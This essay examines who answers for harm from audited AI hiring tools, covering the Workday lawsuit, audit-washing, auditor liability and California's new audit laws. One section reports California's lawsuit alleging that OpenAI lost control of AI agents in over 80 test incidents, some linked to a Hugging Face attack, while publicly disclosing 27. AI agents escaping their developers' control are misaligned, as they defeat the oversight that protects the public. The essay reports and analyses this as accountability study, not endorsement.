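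The judge will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027. The court has already rejected a related argument, that the tools' effects vary too much between employers for a collective case. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court held that the applicants shared the injury of being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, told the court that a vendor could be directly liable for discrimination its AI causes. So regulators sometimes intervene, and vendors may soon be unable to shift responsibility to employers.

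Employers have more trouble blaming others, since discrimination law already applies to them. After the 2025 ruling, the law firm Fisher Phillips advised them to ask vendors how they test for bias and to get contractual assurances (*Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). This is good advice, but an employer that follows it may get a document about sex and race and still be unable to explain a ranking. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law that took effect in October bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

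People who build AI also tend to place part of the responsibility elsewhere. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and companies. The practitioners accepted some responsibility and assigned the rest to the powerful organisations that set the terms of a project, to users, and to AI systems that develop in ways their makers don't control. They were describing their ethical beliefs and none was facing a lawsuit, so spreading responsibility is more than a legal tactic.

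Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member, or each person for their own contribution. Judging each person separately is fairest to the recruiter, but the applicant would have to find out who did what inside two companies. She can much more easily hold the companies responsible and let them sort out the blame internally.

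### An audit in place of an answer

The employer in the example has stopped asking questions because the tool passed an audit. If the vendor encourages this by advertising the tool as "independently audited for bias" without mentioning age, the vendor is audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look acceptable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a bad audit is meaningless at best, and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce.

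The paper's clearest example is Google. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period courts ruled against it in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping laws. Both could happen because such assessors compare a company with its own goals rather than an outside standard.

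The German Marshall Fund's longer example, a civil rights audit of Facebook, seems to illustrate a different problem. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The final 89-page report in 2020 was clearly critical and said that some of the company's decisions represented "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". The auditors had supplied information and judgement, but nobody could impose consequences on Facebook for rejecting their recommendations.

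Heilbrunn (2026) argues in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, a discussion paper from ESCP Business School, that even a thorough audit can weaken accountability. Heilbrunn distinguishes auditability, which means someone can reconstruct a decision and check that people followed the procedure, from accountability, which requires a person who can justify the decision and answer for its effects. For example, an employer might log the version of the ranking tool, the applicant's score and the minute the recruiter opened the list. An auditor could then reconstruct the applicant's rejection in detail, even if nobody at the employer could justify it.

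Heilbrunn draws on two philosophers to explain how this happens. Günther Anders thought people could now produce more than they could imagine or understand. Hannah Arendt described officials who followed procedures instead of thinking about what they were doing. Heilbrunn argues that when managers no longer understand how a system reaches its results, the organisation adds procedures to compensate, and managers then defend a decision by pointing to the dashboard.

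The paper supports this with invented scenarios rather than data, and it probably overestimates how well organisations keep records. The job-matching agency in Barcelona did not record its analysts' search words or their reasons for a shortlist. In the Workday case, the defendant is benefiting from missing data. An outsider without records can hardly begin to question a decision, though good records do not ensure that anyone answers for it.

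Heilbrunn is more persuasive about how procedure can replace judgement. The American laboratories that validated DNA software met a generous reading of their standard, but none said which samples the software should not be used on. If challenged, they could have replied that they had complied with the standard.

### Choices that come back as findings

In the hiring example, somebody at the vendor decided that a good applicant is one who resembles past hires. Once an auditor reports that the tool applies this test equally to men and women, that decision can look like part of a scientific result. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this "bias laundering". A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, an auditor measures the system against that target, and the audit gives the choice authority with the public, even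 if nobody intended this.

One example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used patients' predicted costs to estimate how much care they needed. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the share who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it.

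Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors of important systems to ask four more questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
- Who can contest a decision, and can they reach a human with the power to change it?

Asking the first question would expose the choice to look for people like past hires, and asking the last would show that the 58-year-old had nobody to appeal to. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to make the choice visible so that legislators, courts and affected people can challenge it, but not to decide policy themselves. Their own example of the health algorithm also suggests that experts can help. Researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with how ill patients were, which a technical auditor could do if the audit's scope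 allowed it.

### Blame for the nearest person

If the applicant's case became a scandal, the employer might blame the recruiter. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error.

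The recruiter has less control than it appears. With thousands of applications and an afternoon to read them, nobody is likely to reach number 212. The claim that "a human always makes the final decision" therefore holds, in practice, only for the 30 people at the top of the list. A recruiter who deliberately filtered out people over 50 would still deserve the blame. An investigator can judge whether a recruiter is to blame by asking what they knew, how much time they had and what would have happened if they had ignored the ranking.

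Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes as the policies require. Because the policies offer assurance that someone will, they also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, while responsibility shifts to front-line staff.

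Green's evidence came largely from experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. In an earlier experiment, Green and Yiling Chen gave members of the public an algorithm's estimate and asked them to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. The participants did worse than the algorithm alone, could not judge how accurate it was, and responded to its advice differently depending on the defendant's race. Professionals with more experience, such as judges, might do better.

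*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a later study of recruiting, reports a more hopeful result. It used a score for gender fairness on which higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the candidates whom recruiters picked from them scored 0.791, so the recruiters corrected part of the bias. Recruiters who searched only by hand scored 0.813, but those who reviewed the recommendations and then also searched by hand did better overall.

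This counts against any claim that human oversight never works. It also supports Green's proposal that an organisation should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before it uses an algorithm. Here the evidence would favour having recruiters search for themselves as well as review the AI's choices. But if recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, they may have used them for different kinds of jobs, which could explain part of the difference. The scores also give no information about age.

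### The case for a named expert

None of these dangers shows that the applicant would be better off without an auditor. If nobody had audited the tool, the vendor could say it was fair, and she would have no document to check that claim against. A proper audit report gives the date, the version of the tool and the groups the auditor tested. Her lawyer can see that age is missing from those groups, and can argue that the vendor knew of the gap and sold the tool anyway.

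A court can also question a named auditor. The lawyer could ask why the auditor did not test for age, whether the vendor had discouraged it, and what the working papers contain. A vendor employee could answer some of these questions but would have more reason to protect the company. The auditor has signed a statement that could end their career if it is false.

The signature can also create an enforceable duty. Agreed professional standards would let the applicant show that a competent auditor would have tested for age, or at least warned readers about the omission. Without them, she would have to persuade a court from scratch that the audit was careless.

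Supporters of audits can also reply that adding an expert does not have to spread responsibility too thinly, because the vendor and employer can still owe as much as they did before. In many kinds of case, courts can hold several parties liable for the same injury and let the victim recover the full amount from any of them, leaving the parties to dispute their shares among themselves. If five parties can all avoid answering to the applicant, the problem is more how the law divides their duties than how many of them there are.

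This case is strong only if the applicant can see the audit report and the report names the auditor, which published audits often don't. It also assumes that the auditor owes a duty to someone like her. People have argued about that question in financial auditing for nearly a century.

### What accountants owe to strangers

A company that loses money because its auditor was careless can sue the auditor, since the two have a contract. Outsiders have much more difficulty. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931, New York), a lender had relied on audited accounts that hid a company's insolvency. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make the auditors liable to the lender for carelessness alone, because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court decided that auditors of a company's annual accounts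 owe a duty to its shareholders as a body, to help them supervise the directors, but not to investors deciding whether to buy shares.

Legislators have filled some of the gap. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued securities can sue an auditor who certified false accounts in the offering documents. The buyers don't have to prove that the auditor was careless, because the auditor has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation.

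The job applicant is further from the auditor than any of these people. The lender and the investors had at least read the accounts and acted on them. She never saw the audit report, but was harmed because the employer relied on it. Rules designed for people who rely on a false statement would therefore fit her case badly, and she would probably need a law that expressly protects affected people.

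Liability has not prevented large failures in accounting either. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron's accounts turned out to be false, a jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The firm collapsed, and tens of thousands of people who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs or had to move. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. With only four very large accounting firms left, regulators have good reason to avoid destroying another.

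They can also be too lenient. EY had approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade when Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and banned it from taking on new audits of listed and similar companies for two years. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine. In both cases, investors had lost their money long before anyone punished the auditor.

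### What California's new laws protect

An audit could also shield the company that pays for it. Under an early version of California's SB 813, courts hearing claims for personal injury or property damage would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private organisation had certified its AI model, according to CalMatters. The claimant could still have won, but only by producing evidence to overcome the presumption.

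The law as enacted contains no such presumption. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A company can show the court its audit, and the injured person can point out what the auditor left out. The law also says that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable. So an audit gives a company evidence but not immunity, and the value of that evidence depends on how good the audit was.

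AB 1405, the law that sets up a register of auditors, gives auditors duties mainly to the auditee and the state. From 2029, registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. The audit team must collectively have the skills the audit needs. The auditor must give the auditee a signed report and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The auditor may not punish its employees for reporting its misconduct to the authorities.

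Affected people get less. The text in CalMatters gives them no express right to sue, but anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state agency that runs the register. The agency may investigate, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. The provision on keeping documents may be the most useful one for the 58-year-old, because discrimination can take years to come to light and a court could ask to see the documents.

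### Whom California is suing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state is therefore holding the organisations responsible, which is the simplest of Bovens's options for an outsider. It has not sued individual engineers or the outside evaluators who investigated the attack, and it does not treat the independence of the roughly 700 AI agents involved as an excuse.

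The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders to make the company change its practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted only 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misled user, they could be enormous, but the orders to change its practices may matter more than the penalties in either case.

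OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson cited the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack. But METR's independent investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is central to the state's case. Taking METR's report as clearing the safeguards would repeat the mistake of the employer who took an audit of sex and race as clearing the tool on age.

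The court has not ruled on any of these allegations. If the case continues, OpenAI will have to give evidence, answer questions and accept a judgment, so all of Bovens's elements will be present. Bringing this about required a state government with the power to demand documents.

### What each remedy would change

The applicant's case shows how differently the usual remedies work:

| Remedy | What it would change for her | What it would leave |
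|---|---|---|
| Make auditors liable to affected people | The auditor would have a reason to test for age or refuse the job, and she could sue another party | She would still have to prove that the tool caused her rejections |
| Publish audit reports | She could see that nobody had tested for age | She would not know which employers had used the tool on her |
| Give applicants a right to contest | She could learn her ranking and have a person reconsider her application | She might have to do this 40 times and still not see the pattern |
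| Make companies act on findings | The vendor would have to fix a reported fault or explain why not | Nothing would happen, because nobody had looked for age bias |

A duty to act on findings achieves nothing by itself in this case. It would have helped a great deal in the Facebook audit, where the auditors found the problems but the company could choose which to address. AI auditing has tended to neglect the stage of acting on findings. Kun notes that a seven-stage description of AI audits, which runs from discovering harms to campaigning for change, does not explicitly include discussion with the company or updates to the system.

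Publication would help more people at a lower cost, since one journalist or lawyer who noticed the missing age test could act for everyone. But it might also lead employers to withhold bad audits, as some in New York seem to have done. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring employers to register every tool they use, whether or not they think the audit law covers it, so that a missing report would be easy to notice.

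A right to contest does the most for her, and it could help others if regulators collected the results. One complaint from a 58-year-old proves little, but if 300 people over 50 contested their rankings and reviewers moved 200 of them onto the shortlist, a regulator would have good reason to investigate. For the right to do more than create more people to blame, employers would need to record the reviewers' reasons, and the reviewers would need enough time to read each application properly.

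Auditor liability needs the most care. If an auditor charges $100,000 and faces a 1% chance of a $50 million claim from rejected applicants, the expected cost of the claim is $500,000, five times the fee. Auditors would raise their prices, leave the market or sign only very narrow statements. Narrow statements would encourage the kind of audit that missed age. A cap on damages and compulsory insurance would make the risk manageable, but a low cap would weaken the incentive to be thorough.

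It would be reasonable to hold auditors liable for what they sign, including careless false statements and failures to disclose an important gap, while the vendor and employer remain liable for the discrimination itself. The vendor and employer choose how the tool works and whether to use it, and the auditor usually can't stop them. If the law let them pass the whole cost to the auditor, they would have less reason to fix the tool, and the auditor, like the recruiter, would take the blame for harm they had little power to prevent.
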